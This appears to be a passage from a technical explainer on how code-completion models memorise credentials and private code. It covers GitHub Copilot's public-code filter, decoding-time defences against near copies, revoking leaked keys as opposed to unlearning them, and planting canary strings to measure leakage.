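Copilot's public-code check compares text instead. The 150-character minimum that Salva describes dates from the original version of June 2022, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). According to GitHub's 2026 documentation, Copilot now compares the suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of public repositories on GitHub. A short password can therefore trigger a match if the code around it is public too. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the filter removed more than half of the memorised credentials Copilot suggested.

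Users on individual plans can choose between two settings, and members of an organisation inherit its choice:

- **Block** hides a suggestion if it matches public code or comes close. GitHub doesn't say how close it has to be.
- **Allow** shows the suggestion. If the developer accepts it unchanged, Copilot logs links to the matching files and any licence it found.

The search has only 10 to 20 milliseconds to run, according to GitHub, so it has to be simple. GitHub says that fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) says that the agent ignores the Block setting and only highlights matches in its session logs.

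GitHub refreshes the filter's index every few months, and repositories deleted before a refresh may be missing from it. A model trained earlier may still have memorised their contents. The filter is therefore weakest when someone deletes a repository containing a password but never cancels the password.

### Near copies, private code and behaviour

A tool can also prevent copying while the model writes. *SCOPE* (2025) describes MemFree decoding, which keeps a compact list of short token sequences from protected text. If the next token would complete a listed sequence, the model uses its next choice instead.

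Suppose the list covers the tea shop's table, including `"aunt mo's": 11`. When the model reaches the end of that entry, the filter rejects the token, and the model may write `11.0` instead. The output no longer matches, but it still reveals the steeping time. Ippolito and colleagues argued in 2023 that blocking exact copies doesn't block close variants, so finding no exact copies can give a false sense of privacy. A model that has memorised a passage usually also assigns high probability to slightly altered versions of it, so forbidding the original steers the model towards them.

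More recent measurements by Cooper and colleagues support the argument. They found passages that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but more than an 85% chance of reproducing with small changes. Copilot's Block setting hides near matches as well as exact ones, so changing a space shouldn't defeat it. Any such filter needs a rule for how close a match must be, and a looser rule would hide more of the ordinary code that many programs share.

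*Anchored Decoding* (2026) runs the main model alongside a "safe" one trained only on permissively licensed text, and limits how far the output can depart from what the safe model would write. This closed up to 75% of the measured gap in copying between the two models. The method addresses copyright, but permissively licensed files can still contain passwords. To protect privacy, the safe model would have to be trained on code without the secrets. A completion tool would also have to run both models within its time limit.

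Text filters have a more basic limit with private code. Copilot's index contains only public repositories, so the filter can't distinguish a leaked private function from newly written code. A company could index its own repositories, but a custom model is meant to suggest the company's own code, so hiding every match would defeat its purpose. A better filter could record which repository each passage came from and hide matches only from developers who can't open that repository.

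Even that filter would miss functional memorisation, such as OLMo-3-32B's rewritten version of the Bulgarian commission table. A text-matching rule loose enough to catch it would also flag a lot of unrelated code.

### Why revoking a credential works

If a model has memorised a leaked credential, revoking the credential should come before any unlearning, and it makes most of the unlearning unnecessary. Once the owner revokes it, the service rejects every copy, including those in the model, in old repositories and in a thief's notes. Nobody has to find the copies or prove that the model has forgotten anything. The owner still has to replace the credential in every program that used it and check whether anyone misused it before revocation.

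Unlearning is more useful for personal details than for keys, which can be revoked. A bank can replace a card number, and a person can change an email address with some trouble, but nobody can issue a new date of birth or medical history. Data-protection laws in Europe and California also let people ask companies to delete personal data, which Chu and colleagues give as a reason for developing unlearning.

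The damage from a leaked trade secret is even harder to repair, because a company can change this year's discounts but can't make a competitor forget how it calculates them. The company may also never find out about the leak, whereas use of a stolen key can show up in a service's access logs.

### Testing a model with planted strings

A developer can estimate these risks before release by planting invented secrets, called canaries, in the training corpus. Leaking them harms nobody, and the developer knows exactly which ones the model was trained on and how often.

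The developer generates random strings, called canaries, in a realistic format, such as `tea_` followed by 24 characters, and puts them in ordinary-looking files. Some appear once and others many times. The developer also keeps similar strings out of the corpus as controls. Some canaries should go in before the cleaning stage to test whether the scanners catch them. Those meant to test the model should go in afterwards, because the scanners would otherwise remove them.

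After training, the developer supplies the code before each canary and requests many completions. The results might look like this invented example:

| Copies in the corpus | Strings planted | Strings reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 61 |

Unrepeated secrets may leak despite the zero in the first row. If 3% of them leaked, a test of 100 would find no leaks about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At that rate, a model trained on a million unrepeated secrets could leak 30,000 of them.

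The developer can also rank each planted string against the control strings by probability, as in the earlier test of the tea shop's function. This is more sensitive than the completion test, because a first place among many controls is good evidence of memorisation even if the model never writes the string out. Repeating the completion test through the finished editor shows how much protection the filters add.

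Random strings can represent keys in a memorisation test but not a pricing formula, so Meeus and colleagues suggest developing functional canaries. A developer could plant several differently written versions of an invented function with arbitrary rates, then run the model's completions to see whether they return the same rates.

Canaries could also provide the missing test of unlearning for code. The developer would erase half of the strings the model had memorised, compress the model as it would be for release, and then train it briefly on related files that contain none of the strings. If the erased strings then ranked higher than the controls, the model would still retain some trace of them.
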